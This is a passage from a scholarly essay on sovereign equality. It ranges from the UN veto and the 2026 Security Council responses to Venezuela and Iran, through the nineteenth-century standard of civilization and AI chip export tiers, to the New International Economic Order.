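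Events at San Francisco make that consent look less free, because Connally made plain that the alternative to a Charter with a veto was no Charter. International law treats a treaty as void if a state signed it under the threat of force, but refusing to found an organisation is not such a threat, so nobody seriously disputes the Charter's validity. The smaller states were bargaining from a weak position. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, explain that this tends to happen because states with more resources and less need for cooperation have the advantage in setting its terms. These states still need lasting cooperation from the others, so they bind themselves to respect some rights of the weak. In exchange, they take most of the gains and shape the procedures in their own favour.

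The states that joined later had even less choice. Only 51 of today's 193 members were founders, and many of the others were colonies in 1945. They had to accept the Charter as written, and they needed the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member could veto. China vetoed Bangladesh's application in 1972. A state could stay out or leave, but it would have no vote in the General Assembly and would remain just as exposed to the great powers. Switzerland did well enough outside the UN until 2002, but few newly independent states had its wealth or secure position.

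The newcomers did gain some influence through numbers. In 1963 the Assembly voted to raise the number of elected Council members from six to ten, without changing the veto. Only one permanent member voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965.

Consent explains why the veto is lawful, but it does much less to reconcile the veto with equality, because parties can agree to be unequal. A stronger, practical defence is that without the veto the great powers would probably have stayed out of the UN, as the United States stayed out of the League, and that a UN that tried to use force against one of them could have started a world war. That defence depends on the five permanent members being the states whose opposition would be most dangerous, so it weakens as power moves elsewhere.

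### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces removed President Nicolás Maduro and his wife from Venezuela. The UN Security Council held an emergency meeting two days later. Venezuela's representative warned of a message "that the law is optional", according to the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security* (2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called the capture a "law enforcement operation", in remarks published by Just Security. Colombia spoke of grave violations of Venezuelan sovereignty, and France said the operation violated the principle against using force. Most other European and African members defended the Charter in general terms without directly accusing the United States of violating it.

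Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) found that by 1 February no Council member had proposed a resolution or a follow-up meeting, and nobody had taken the matter to the General Assembly. Earlier American interventions had met more resistance. After the invasion of Grenada in 1983, three non-aligned members of the Council put a resolution condemning it to a vote. The United States vetoed the resolution, and the Assembly then passed a similar text by 108 votes to 9. After the invasion of Panama in 1989, Britain and France joined the United States in vetoing a condemnation, and the Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20.

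The veto explains why the Security Council could not condemn the United States over Venezuela, but no state has a veto in the General Assembly, which was also silent. Material inequality mattered more here than the legal privilege. Security Council Report points to states' dependence on the United States. European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine, Colombia was trying to repair its relations with Washington, and Venezuela had to deal with the United States under new circumstances. Russia could be accused of hypocrisy because of its own war in Ukraine.

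Eight weeks after the Venezuelan operation, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which struck back at American bases and several neighbouring states. The Council met the same day. Israel claimed that the operation was fully in line with the Charter, and Iran replied that it met none of the criteria for lawful self-defence (United Nations, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*). Pakistan condemned the attacks on Iran, and Colombia said that no state may attack another to change its regime. Most members stopped short of explicitly condemning the United States and Israel (PassBlue, *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran*, 2026).

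On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting, without naming any of them, received four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions. It fell five votes short, so it would have failed even without the American veto that some newspapers reported. Latvia said it agreed with the draft's values but voted against it because Russia was violating them daily (Mishra, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, 2026).

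On 7 April Russia and China vetoed Bahrain's draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, which had won eleven votes, with Colombia and Pakistan abstaining. According to UN News' *Security Council* (2026), Russia's ambassador complained that the text did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. In September the same two states blocked the renewal of a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, again despite eleven votes in favour.

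Taken alone, Resolution 2817 is defensible, because Iranian missiles and drones hit states that denied any part in the attack on Iran. But it condemned only Iran's use of force, and the American veto ensured that the Security Council could not condemn the attack on Iran. Simpson has suggested viewing the broadest doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. If powerful states could also decide for themselves which future threats justify an attack, they would need the veto only to block the Council's objections.

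Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir that uses AI to analyse intelligence, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the opening attack. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Using software to help choose targets does not affect whether a war is lawful, but the speed of an attack matters to the Council because its members have to negotiate a text before they can vote on it. In this case, the first vote came eleven days after the first strikes.

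### Nuclear weapons and votes at the IMF

The Non-Proliferation Treaty identifies its privileged states by a 1967 cut-off date instead of by name. The five that qualify as nuclear powers are also the Council's five permanent members. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A party can withdraw on three months' notice. These terms make the treaty easier to defend as a bargain than the veto, but the nuclear powers have kept their side of it poorly, since all five still have nuclear arsenals more than half a century later. Each of the five can also block any amendment to the treaty, as it can block Charter amendments under Article 108.

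Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked it in February, citing its nuclear programme. The treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear power, and Israel has never joined, as the Arab League's observer pointed out at the Security Council's emergency meeting.

At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, each member has the same small number of basic votes, plus votes in proportion to its quota (roughly its financial stake). The United States has about 16.5% of the total. Because the most important decisions need 85%, it can block them alone, although it is not named as a privileged state in the IMF's articles. A country that grows richer can gain votes, but changing the quotas also needs 85%. A 2010 agreement to shift votes towards emerging economies took effect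 only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

### What a privilege for AI powers would look like

No treaty gives the leading AI states a special legal status, and permanent membership of the Security Council would be a poor basis for one. Only two of the five permanent members, the United States and China, are clearly among the leaders. In Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models for 2025, France and Britain were behind South Korea, and Russia did not appear.

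A voting scheme like the IMF's might weight votes by compute. Based on the United Nations panel's figures, this would give the United States about three-quarters of the votes. The IMF's largest member can block major decisions but needs allies to pass anything. Under a compute-weighted scheme, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone, so other states would have little reason to join.

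A scheme like the Non-Proliferation Treaty might allow frontier training only in states that had trained a model above some threshold before a set date. Other states would give up frontier training in return for access to the permitted models, and would presumably want a guarantee that no government or company could switch that access off. But bomb-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model, and the best of these are only a few months behind the closed ones. The cut-off date would therefore have to be enforced by controlling chips and data centres more than models.

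States could write such a treaty without amending the Charter. But if they relied on the Security Council to enforce it, the veto would still apply. The United States and China could each veto measures against themselves, and Russia could veto measures even without a frontier model of its own. The two leading AI powers therefore already have much of the legal protection they might want, and a new privilege would mainly help them restrain other states.

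Smaller states could refuse to sign, as Barbosa did in 1907. His refusal worked because a world court needs the world's states as members. Training a frontier model doesn't require other states' agreement, but it does depend on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers. The Dutch government could ask for a privileged seat in exchange for continued supply. Taiwan has at least as much to offer, but without wider recognition as a state, it would struggle to be admitted to the negotiations.

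## The standard of civilization and graded sovereignty

In the nineteenth century, European governments and their lawyers used recognition to determine which peoples had full rights under international law. Historians call their test the standard of civilization. It denied most of the world's peoples the normal rights of a state, whereas legalised hegemony gives a few states additional rights.

### Who counted as civilised

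James Lorimer, a law professor in Edinburgh, stated the ranking most openly in *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883–84). He divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage zones and matched each to a degree of recognition. The states of Europe and the independent states of the Americas had full political recognition. Turkey, Persia, Siam, China and Japan had partial recognition, so only some of the law applied to them. Everyone else had "natural or mere human recognition", which brought no political standing. Lorimer did not believe in sovereign equality even among Europeans. He thought all states deserved recognition as states, but not as equals, because they were not equal.

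His ranking was partly racial. He doubted that the Turks belonged to the "progressive races" and regretted that Europe had given them the rights of civilised states. Yet he thought Japan might earn full recognition if it kept progressing at the same rate for another twenty years.

By 1912 Oppenheim was describing the ranking as a set of conditions for joining an existing group of states. A new member had to be a civilised state in constant contact with the existing members, accept international law, and have the existing members' agreement to join. It did not have to be Christian. A state counted as civilised if its government and people could understand the law and apply it to others. Put this way, the test sounds like ordinary reciprocity, since a government that arrests foreign envoys has little basis for demanding immunity for its own.

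But the existing members judged whether a candidate had passed. Oppenheim held that a state became a legal person through recognition "only and exclusively", that no new state had a right to be recognised, and that granting recognition was a matter of policy. Other lawyers, such as William Hall, thought a new state joined by right and that recognition merely confirmed its membership. They too meant only civilised states, so their theory would have helped China little. States could also attach conditions to recognition. In 1878 the powers recognised Bulgaria, Montenegro, Serbia and Romania on condition that they imposed no religious disabilities on their subjects, and Oppenheim thought a breach would have given those powers a right to intervene.

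Members dealt with outsiders at their discretion, and Oppenheim admitted that their practice was often "arbitrary and barbarous". His own list of members makes it hard to believe that civilization was the real test. It included the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium had run as a personal possession, using forced labour on a vast and deadly scale, until Belgium annexed it in 1908. He classed Abyssinia, a Christian empire that had defeated an Italian army in 1896, as a doubtful case.

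Gerrit Gong worked out what governments demanded in practice in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). He found five requirements:

- The state protected life, property and freedom of trade, travel and religion, especially for foreigners.
- It had an organised bureaucracy and some ability to defend itself.
- It observed international law, including the laws of war, and had courts and published codes that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike.
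- It maintained permanent diplomatic relations.
- It broadly followed the customs of "civilised" society, which condemned slavery, polygamy and the burning of widows.

Much of this list concerns how safe a country was for visiting merchants. The last item was open-ended, and members did not apply it to themselves. The United States, for example, kept slavery until 1865 without losing legal standing. The second item made military strength part of the test, which mattered greatly to Japan.

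### Consular courts in China and Japan

Unequal treaties were the usual means of enforcing the standard. They gave foreigners privileges in a country without giving that country's people the same privileges abroad. After losing the First Opium War to Britain, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, opening five ports and ceding Hong Kong Island. Further treaties with Britain and the United States over the next two years removed their citizens from Chinese criminal jurisdiction. A British sailor who killed someone in Shanghai would face a British consul applying British law. The treaties also fixed China's tariffs and contained most-favoured-nation clauses, so a privilege China conceded to one power passed to the others.

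In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the international lawyer Antony Anghie examines an oddity in this arrangement. Only a state with legal capacity can make a binding treaty, so European lawyers had to treat China as sovereign enough to give up its jurisdiction but not to exercise it.

Japan accepted similar terms in 1858, under the threat of American and European warships. The Japanese saw how consular courts could favor foreigners after the British steamer *Normanton* sank off their coast in 1886. The captain and his European crew reached safety, while all 25 Japanese passengers drowned. A British consular inquiry cleared the captain. After a public outcry, a second British court sentenced him to three months in prison.

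Western governments made legal reform a condition for giving up these courts. Japan hired the French jurist Gustave Boissonade, who drafted a penal code that took effect in 1882, and it adopted a constitution in 1889. Its foreign ministers also offered to put foreign judges on Japanese courts, at least for cases involving foreigners. Many Japanese thought this as humiliating as the consular courts. Protests defeated one such plan in 1887, and in 1889 an opponent of a later plan threw a bomb at the foreign minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, who lost a leg.

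Britain agreed on 16 July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan. The change took effect in 1899, after Japan had brought its new legal codes into force. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

Britain signed its treaty with Japan nine days before Japan's war with China began, so winning that war doesn't fully explain how Japan gained equality. Japan already had a modern army and navy, and Britain had reason to want a friend against Russia. The United States, Russia, Germany and France signed their own treaties only after the fighting had started, when Japan's strength was even clearer. Legal reform was probably necessary, and military strength made it hard to keep claiming that the reforms were inadequate. Oppenheim dated Japan's arrival as a great power from the war. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō remarked bitterly in 1906 that Westerners had thought his country barbarous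 while it practised the arts of peace and called it civilised once it began killing people in Manchuria.

Japan did not try to abolish the standard of civilization after meeting it. It had imposed consular jurisdiction on Korea in 1876, and it acquired the same privilege in China after defeating China in war. When Japan annexed Korea in 1910, it declared foreigners there subject to Japanese jurisdiction and let the other powers' consular courts finish only their pending cases, according to the text that Oppenheim reprints. The annexation thus ended Western jurisdiction in Korea without restoring Korea's own. Japan's new status did not settle the question of race either. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan proposed adding a reference to the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals to the League of Nations Covenant. Eleven of the seventeen votes were in favour,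 but President Woodrow Wilson, in the chair, ruled that the proposal needed unanimity.

China waited longer. In 1902 Britain promised to give up its courts there once it was satisfied with Chinese law and its administration, which left the decision to Britain, the party that benefited from the courts. In 1926 an international commission that included Japan still found China's reforms insufficient. Britain and the United States gave up their remaining jurisdiction in January 1943, when China was their ally against Japan and Japan occupied much of the country. No sudden improvement in Chinese courts explains the timing. In 1945 China became a permanent member of the Security Council.

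### The League's three classes

The League of Nations turned the ranking into a system of administration. After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire as mandates instead of annexing them. Article 22 of the Covenant described the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and their development as "a sacred trust of civilisation". It sorted the territories into three groups, later called classes A, B and C.

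| Class | Territories | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, Palestine with Transjordan | Provisionally recognised as independent nations, with "advice and assistance" from Britain or France |
| B | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, most of Togoland and Cameroon | Direct foreign administration, with bans on abuses such as the slave trade and equal trading rights for League members |
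| C | South West Africa, New Guinea, Western Samoa, Nauru, the former German islands of the North Pacific | Foreign administration under the ruling state's own laws, as part of its territory |

The administering governments had to report each year to a commission in Geneva, which was more supervision than any colony had. But the inhabitants had no comparable say, and the commission had little power to compel anyone. Within a generation, Japan went from being subject to the standard of civilization to applying it, as administrator of the North Pacific islands. Nauru began as a class C mandate and appeared before the International Court of Justice as Australia's legal equal seventy years later.

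Iraq was the only mandate to become independent and join the League. In 1931 the commission listed what a territory would need before independence, including a settled government, the capacity to defend itself, adequate revenue, and courts that gave regular justice to all. The list clearly resembles Gong's requirements. Iraq joined in 1932, although Britain kept air bases there under a 1930 treaty and Iraq could hardly have defended itself against a major power.

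### Resolution 1514 and the argument about what survived

The UN General Assembly rejected tests of this kind on 14 December 1960, when it adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. The nine abstainers included Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and the United States. Paragraph 3 of the resolution barred the use of inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation as a pretext for delaying independence, so no item on the 1931 list could still justify delay. In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands, the International Court of Justice treated the resolution as declaring a customary right to self-determination, so the resolution's legal weight no longer depends only on the Assembly's vote.

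Some of the old vocabulary remains in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, under which the court still applies the general principles of law "recognized by civilized nations". Article 4 of the UN Charter requires new members to be able, in the organisation's judgment, to carry out their Charter obligations. This requirement resembles Oppenheim's first condition, but the UN has applied it lightly. Liechtenstein, which the League of Nations rejected in 1920 largely because it was so small, joined the UN in 1990.

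Anghie thinks much more than vocabulary survived. In his account, colonialism shaped the main ideas of international law, including sovereignty itself. Lawyers repeatedly described a difference between a universal, civilised culture and a backward one, then devised ways of closing the gap by reforming the backward one. He calls this the "dynamic of difference" and follows it from sixteenth-century Spanish writing on the Americas, through the mandates, to the World Bank's programmes of "good governance". Colonies gained legal independence, he argues, when their economies already depended on others. (The economic demands that followed independence were an attempt to change this.)

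Ntina Tzouvala, in *Capitalism as Civilisation* (2020), describes the standard as a way of arguing that moves between two positions. The first, the "logic of improvement", is that a people can gain equal rights by remaking its laws and economy on a capitalist model. The second, the "logic of biology", is that it can never quite gain them because of what it is. Lorimer's hopes for Japan fit the first position, and his contempt for the Turks fits the second. Tzouvala's modern examples include the reforms that the American-led occupation imposed on Iraq after 2003 and the doctrine that a state may use force against armed groups in another country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them.

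Other writers see a real break. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1947 that modern international law made no distinction between civilised and uncivilised states in matters of recognition. Robert Jackson's account of weak African states depends on the same change, because those states survived without passing any test of capacity. Jack Donnelly argued in 1998 that human rights had become something like a new standard of civilization, but a more defensible one because it also binds Western governments.

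Anghie and Tzouvala argue persuasively that powerful governments still identify a defect in a weaker country and offer it better treatment in return for reform. But the legal consequences have changed a great deal. In 1900, China could not try a Briton for murder in Shanghai, but governments no longer lose jurisdiction over foreigners because others think badly of their courts. The nearest modern equivalent is an agreement that exempts visiting soldiers from local courts for some offences, and the United States has such agreements with Germany and Japan as well as with poorer countries.

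The "unwilling or unable" doctrine is harder to reconcile with the view that international law has fully abandoned the standard of civilization. It would make a state's protection from force depend on its capacity, as judged by the attacker. Only a minority of states have endorsed it.

### The American tiers of January 2025

Technology also counted in the old ranking. In *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989), the historian Michael Adas shows that nineteenth-century Europeans increasingly cited railways, steamships and factories, more than Christianity, as proof of their superiority. A government that sorts countries by their access to AI might therefore seem to be reviving the standard of civilization.

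The most obvious candidate is the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. The first tier, the United States and 18 allies and partners, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. The second tier, more than a hundred countries, had a default ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. The third tier, about two dozen adversaries and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. The White House referred to "key allies and partners" and "countries of concern", but its fact sheet did not name the countries of concern, as Global Times (2025) reported from Beijing.

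The middle tier caused the most resentment. It included 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland, a NATO ally. A government could double its ceiling by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's. This resembles the bargain offered to Japan. In both cases, the weaker state could get better treatment by reforming, and the stronger party decided whether the reform was sufficient.

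Being in a lower tier had very different consequences. Poland could still regulate AI and try foreigners in its own courts, and its vote at the UN counted as much as before. It could also buy chips from anyone else willing to sell them. International law gives no state a general right to buy another state's goods. But World Trade Organization rules restrict discrimination between members, on exports as well as imports, so the United States might have had to rely on the exception for essential security interests. Poland could have brought that trade dispute as the legal equal of the United States. Taiwan's place in the first tier, without general recognition as a state, suggests that the ranking did not depend on legal status.

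The rule came closest to altering legal rights where it applied outside American territory. Caixin Global's *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reports that it required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, including models that foreign companies had trained abroad on American chips. Consular courts had also applied one country's law inside another, but they displaced the local courts. The American licence requirement would have applied alongside local law, and the other country's government could still have made its own rules for the same company. The rule was still mainly a limit on trade, though its claim to jurisdiction was contestable. Whether export controls can amount to unlawful coercion is a separate question.

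On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, most of which companies would have had to follow from 15 May. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The department was talking about diplomacy, but its wording suggests that a list of customers can quickly come to look like a ranking of nations.

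Older American controls, from 2022 and 2023, outlasted the tiers. They require licences for advanced chips going to China and a number of other destinations, so they still treat countries differently, but they don't set national ceilings worldwide. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed some sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, instead of presuming refusal. Fudan University describes another chip rule that the department was reportedly considering in March 2026 and then withdrew, and a separate programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. These measures affect who may buy what from American companies, but they don't change any buyer's legal standing.

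### China's draft controls

China has proposed restrictions of its own. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they would ban or restrict. They took comments until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register before exporting any technology on the draft, including by selling a foreign buyer a firm that owns it.

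The draft classifies models rather than countries. Rong (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that it would restrict a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. The training threshold matches the one for model weights in the American Diffusion Rule. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but foreigners could still use it through an app or a programming interface.

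Under that last distinction, countries without frontier models could use a closed Chinese model on the developer's servers, but might need Beijing's permission to have their own copy. Since no supplier can switch off a copy, the exemption for open models is worth more to these countries than the freedom to use an app.

The Ministry of Commerce says the draft targets no particular country and that China wants cooperation based on equality and mutual benefit. It also promises easier exports for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. This favors members over non-members, though less strongly than the American tiers favor some countries over others, and a government can presumably gain the preference by joining. Non-members would keep all their existing legal rights, so this too is a limit on trade.

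European regulation has been compared with the standard of civilisation more directly than either country's export rules have. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) criticise the idea that foreign companies endorse European values when they follow the European Union's AI rules. They argue that companies mostly comply because losing the European market would be expensive, and that treating this as moral agreement repeats "a familiar civilizational script". Their point about consent is a good one, and it would also apply to Japan's legal codes. But a company that rejects the EU's rules loses customers, whereas Japan would have gone without jurisdiction on its own soil if it had not adopted the codes.

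The standard of civilization would truly be revived if states lost legal rights because they lacked technology. Suppose criminals in a poor country used a downloaded AI model to attack foreign hospitals, and the country's government lacked the expertise to find them. If a stronger state then claimed a right to disable computers there because the government was "unable" to act, the inviolability of a state's territory would depend on its technical capacity. The state with the better AI would also judge whether the other state's AI was good enough.

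## The New International Economic Order and the demand for material equality

Most colonies that became independent after 1945 went on exporting the same crops and minerals as before, often through the same foreign companies. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, called this neo-colonialism, as Anghie recalls in *Global Justice and the NIEO*. In the 1970s the new states used their majority in the UN General Assembly to demand control over their resources, better prices, more aid and access to technology. They called this programme the New International Economic Order and argued that their legal equality meant little without it.

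### Independence without economic control

Mohammed Bedjaoui, an Algerian jurist who later sat on the International Court of Justice, made the fullest legal case. He knew the problem first-hand, because Algeria had sent him to Paris as ambassador to renegotiate its oil concessions with France, according to Mallard's *We Owe You Nothing* (2021). Bedjaoui's *Pour un nouvel ordre économique international* (1979) describes colonial law as a law of confiscation, under which colonies supplied raw materials and bought finished goods. Independence ended their legal subordination but left much of this trade in place. Bedjaoui therefore wanted to redefine sovereign equality so that each state would recover "the basic elements of its national independence on the economic level" (English edition, quoted in Koskenniemi and Kari).

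Bedjaoui thought the new states had discovered that they could draw strength from acting together and from the industrial countries' dependence on their oil and raw materials. He also hoped that General Assembly resolutions could become a modern source of law, since the states that gained from the old rules had little reason to accept new ones by treaty. But he recognised that law usually consolidates an existing situation, which makes it an awkward tool for changing one.

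In *Worldmaking after Empire*, the political theorist Adom Getachew (2019) argues that the leaders of this generation, including Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica, tried to reorder the world as well as found nation-states. On her account, they sought non-domination, meaning that no state should be at another's mercy. A country that depends on selling one crop, and has no influence over its price, can be at the mercy of its buyers even if they never violate its legal rights.

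Manley complained that countries like his had the role of "planter and reaper" in the world economy (quoted in Boston Review, 2018). Jamaica mined bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but foreign companies made the metal elsewhere and earned more from it. In 1974 his government imposed a levy on bauxite that rose with the price of aluminium. Revenue increased sharply, though the companies later moved much of their production to other countries.

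Supporters of the new order took the welfare state as a model. Workers in rich countries had used votes and unions to win a larger share of national income. Poor states hoped to do something similar with their votes at the UN, but the General Assembly, unlike a national parliament, cannot tax the rich.

### What the resolutions demanded

The campaign began with natural resources. In 1952 Chile proposed that the right of peoples to self-determination should include "permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources". The word "permanent" mattered because colonial rulers and weak governments had signed concessions lasting decades. Ten years later the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. France and South Africa voted against it.

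*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* (1963) was a compromise, which is why the United States and Britain voted for it. It lets a state nationalise foreign property for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, but the state must pay "appropriate compensation" under both its own rules and international law, and must honour investment agreements it has freely made. Western governments took "appropriate" to mean prompt, adequate and effective payment, the formula that US Secretary of State Cordell Hull had pressed on Mexico in 1938. A poor country that had to pay the full value at once, in foreign currency, could rarely afford to nationalise.

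By 1974 the new states were bargaining from a stronger position, because the main oil exporters had just raised the price of oil roughly fourfold. On 1 May the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration and a Programme of Action without a vote. The Declaration, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3201 (S-VI)* (1974), states that developing countries had 70% of the world's people but 30% of its income. It gives every state a right to nationalise and does not mention compensation for the owners. It calls for compensation only for peoples under foreign or colonial rule whose resources were exploited.

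In December the Assembly turned these demands into a list of rights and duties, the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States.

| Subject | Resolution 1803 (1962) | Declaration and Programme of Action (May 1974) | Charter (December 1974) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Allowed for public purposes, with "appropriate compensation" under national and international law | A right of every state, free from economic or political coercion | Allowed, with "appropriate compensation" under national law and whatever circumstances the state considers relevant |
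| Commodity prices | No demand | A fair relation between export and import prices, and support for producers' associations | A duty to cooperate in adjusting export prices to import prices, and a right to form producers' associations |
| Aid | No conditions that conflict with the recipient's interests | More help, free of political or military conditions | Larger flows of resources to developing countries |
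| Technology | Exchanges that further independent development | Access on better terms, help with research, and an international code of conduct | A right of every state to benefit from advances in science and technology |

The producers' associations were meant to repeat the oil exporters' success. The UN General Assembly's *Programme of Action on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* envisaged joint marketing by countries that exported the same commodity.

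The Charter's article on nationalisation was the most disputed. It dropped the reference to international law and sent disputes over compensation to the courts of the nationalising state, unless all the states concerned agreed on another method. Fourteen industrialised countries proposed amendments in committee without success. The UN General Assembly (1974) then adopted the Charter by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The sixteen states that voted against or abstained held much of the capital and technology that the Charter was meant to transfer. Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, West Germany, Britain and the United States voted against, and France, Japan, Canada and Italy were among those that abstained.

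A year later the Assembly voted 114 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to call for the Charter's implementation (*U.N. General Assembly Resolution on the Implementation of the Charter*, 1976). But votes alone could not implement the Charter. When the Assembly adopted the May declaration, the official who presented it had told delegates that it was "now up to the Member States" to carry it out.

### Texaco v. Libya

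In 1973 and 1974 Libya nationalised the local assets of two American oil companies, Texaco and Standard Oil of California. Libya had promised in their concessions not to change the terms without their consent. The companies invoked an arbitration clause, but Libya refused to take part, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a French law professor, René-Jean Dupuy, as sole arbitrator. Libya did send a memorandum citing General Assembly resolutions in defence of its right to nationalise.

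Dupuy asked which states had supported each resolution. In his 1977 award he held that Resolution 1803 reflected customary law, because rich and poor states with different economic systems had voted for it. Most of the major capital-exporting states had refused to support the Charter's article on nationalisation, so he regarded the article as a proposal for new law. He found that Libya had broken its contracts and ordered it to restore the concessions. Libya settled later that year by giving the companies crude oil worth $152 million.

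Dupuy's order that Libya restore the concessions was unusual, since two other arbitrators heard similar claims against Libya and did not order this. His way of assessing resolutions has lasted much better. It respects each state's right to refuse a new rule. But the older Western rule on compensation formed when many of the new states were colonies with no say in it. Requiring the consent of the states that benefited from the old rule let them delay its replacement indefinitely.

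### Why the new order failed

Rich states had also been building a system of arbitration that did not depend on the Assembly. Koskenniemi and Kari trace it from a 1958 convention on enforcing arbitral awards, through a World Bank arbitration centre in 1966, to investment treaties that from 1969 let foreign companies take a government to arbitration without its consent to each case. Forji Amin (2026) argues in *Revisiting the Charter on Economic Rights and Duties of States* that the spread of such treaties helped push the Charter aside.

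Developing countries signed these treaties in large numbers. The American lawyer Andrew Guzman plausibly argued in 1998 that they did so because, although they gained as a group from resisting the Hull formula, each could attract investment away from the others by accepting it. Their majority in the Assembly did not stop this competition.

The oil weapon also proved hard to copy. Buyers of copper or bauxite could often find another supplier or a substitute, and high oil prices hurt the many poor countries that imported oil. Some borrowed heavily to pay for it. When American interest rates rose steeply after 1979, their debts became much more expensive, and in August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay. Dozens of governments turned to the IMF, where their creditors had most of the votes, and their need for emergency loans left them in a weak position to demand a new economic order.

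In *Adom Getachew on Anticolonial Worldmaking of the Past and Present* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs), Getachew says the 1970s offered a real but limited opportunity, which had gone by the time Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher were in office. She contrasts this with the view of Samir Amin and Immanuel Wallerstein, two theorists of economic dependency, who thought the New International Economic Order was always futile. They believed that rich states would never concede, and that deeper integration into the world economy would strengthen its hierarchy anyway. The claim about integration now looks doubtful, because South Korea and China grew much richer by exporting more, though both closely controlled foreign investment while they were catching up.

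The states agreed to create a Common Fund to help stabilise commodity markets, but the G77's *Raw Materials* reports only limited progress on agreements for particular commodities.

Negotiations on the technology code opened in Geneva in 1978. Developing countries wanted a binding code that would ban certain clauses in technology contracts, such as those requiring the recipient to buy parts from the supplier or hand over any improvements. Western governments preferred voluntary guidelines and wanted to forbid only clauses that unduly restricted competition. The two sides also disagreed about transfers within a multinational company and which country's law should govern disputes. They had settled much of the text by 1985, when the last full session ended, but never resolved these points. The UN gave up the effort in the early 1990s.

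The law then moved in the opposite direction. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property made strong patent protection compulsory, though poorer members had extra time to comply. It requires rich members to encourage technology transfer, but only to the least developed countries. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention would have required seabed mining companies to sell their technology to a UN mining enterprise on fair commercial terms if the enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Another agreement in 1994 removed that obligation before the convention came into force.

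Other demands succeeded. Oil exporters took control of their reserves, and coastal states gained the 200-mile zones that now earn Tuvalu its fishing income. In 2005 the International Court of Justice recognised permanent sovereignty over natural resources as customary law. States could largely put these claims into effect within their own territory or waters, whereas the demands that required someone else to hand over money or knowledge mostly failed.

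### Equality between states and poverty within them

A transfer from a rich state to a poor one may never reach poor people. The American political scientist Robert Tucker raised this objection in the 1970s, suspecting that governments demanding equality between states had no intention of providing it among their own citizens. Equatorial Guinea later became one of Africa's richest countries per head after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but much of its population stayed poor while the president's family grew very wealthy.

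The first paragraph of Resolution 1803 requires states to use their resources for "the well-being of the people", but the resolution gives those people no way to enforce the requirement.

*Global Egalitarianism*, a reply to Tucker, accepts that transfers between states may do little without reforms inside poor societies, but treats this as a reason for caution about particular transfers, not as a refutation of the case for global equality. This seems right, since inequality inside the United States does not cancel American rights over American oil, and a government with no revenue cannot redistribute anything. The harder problem is who would judge whether a recipient had reformed enough, because leaving that judgment to donors would recall the standard of civilization.

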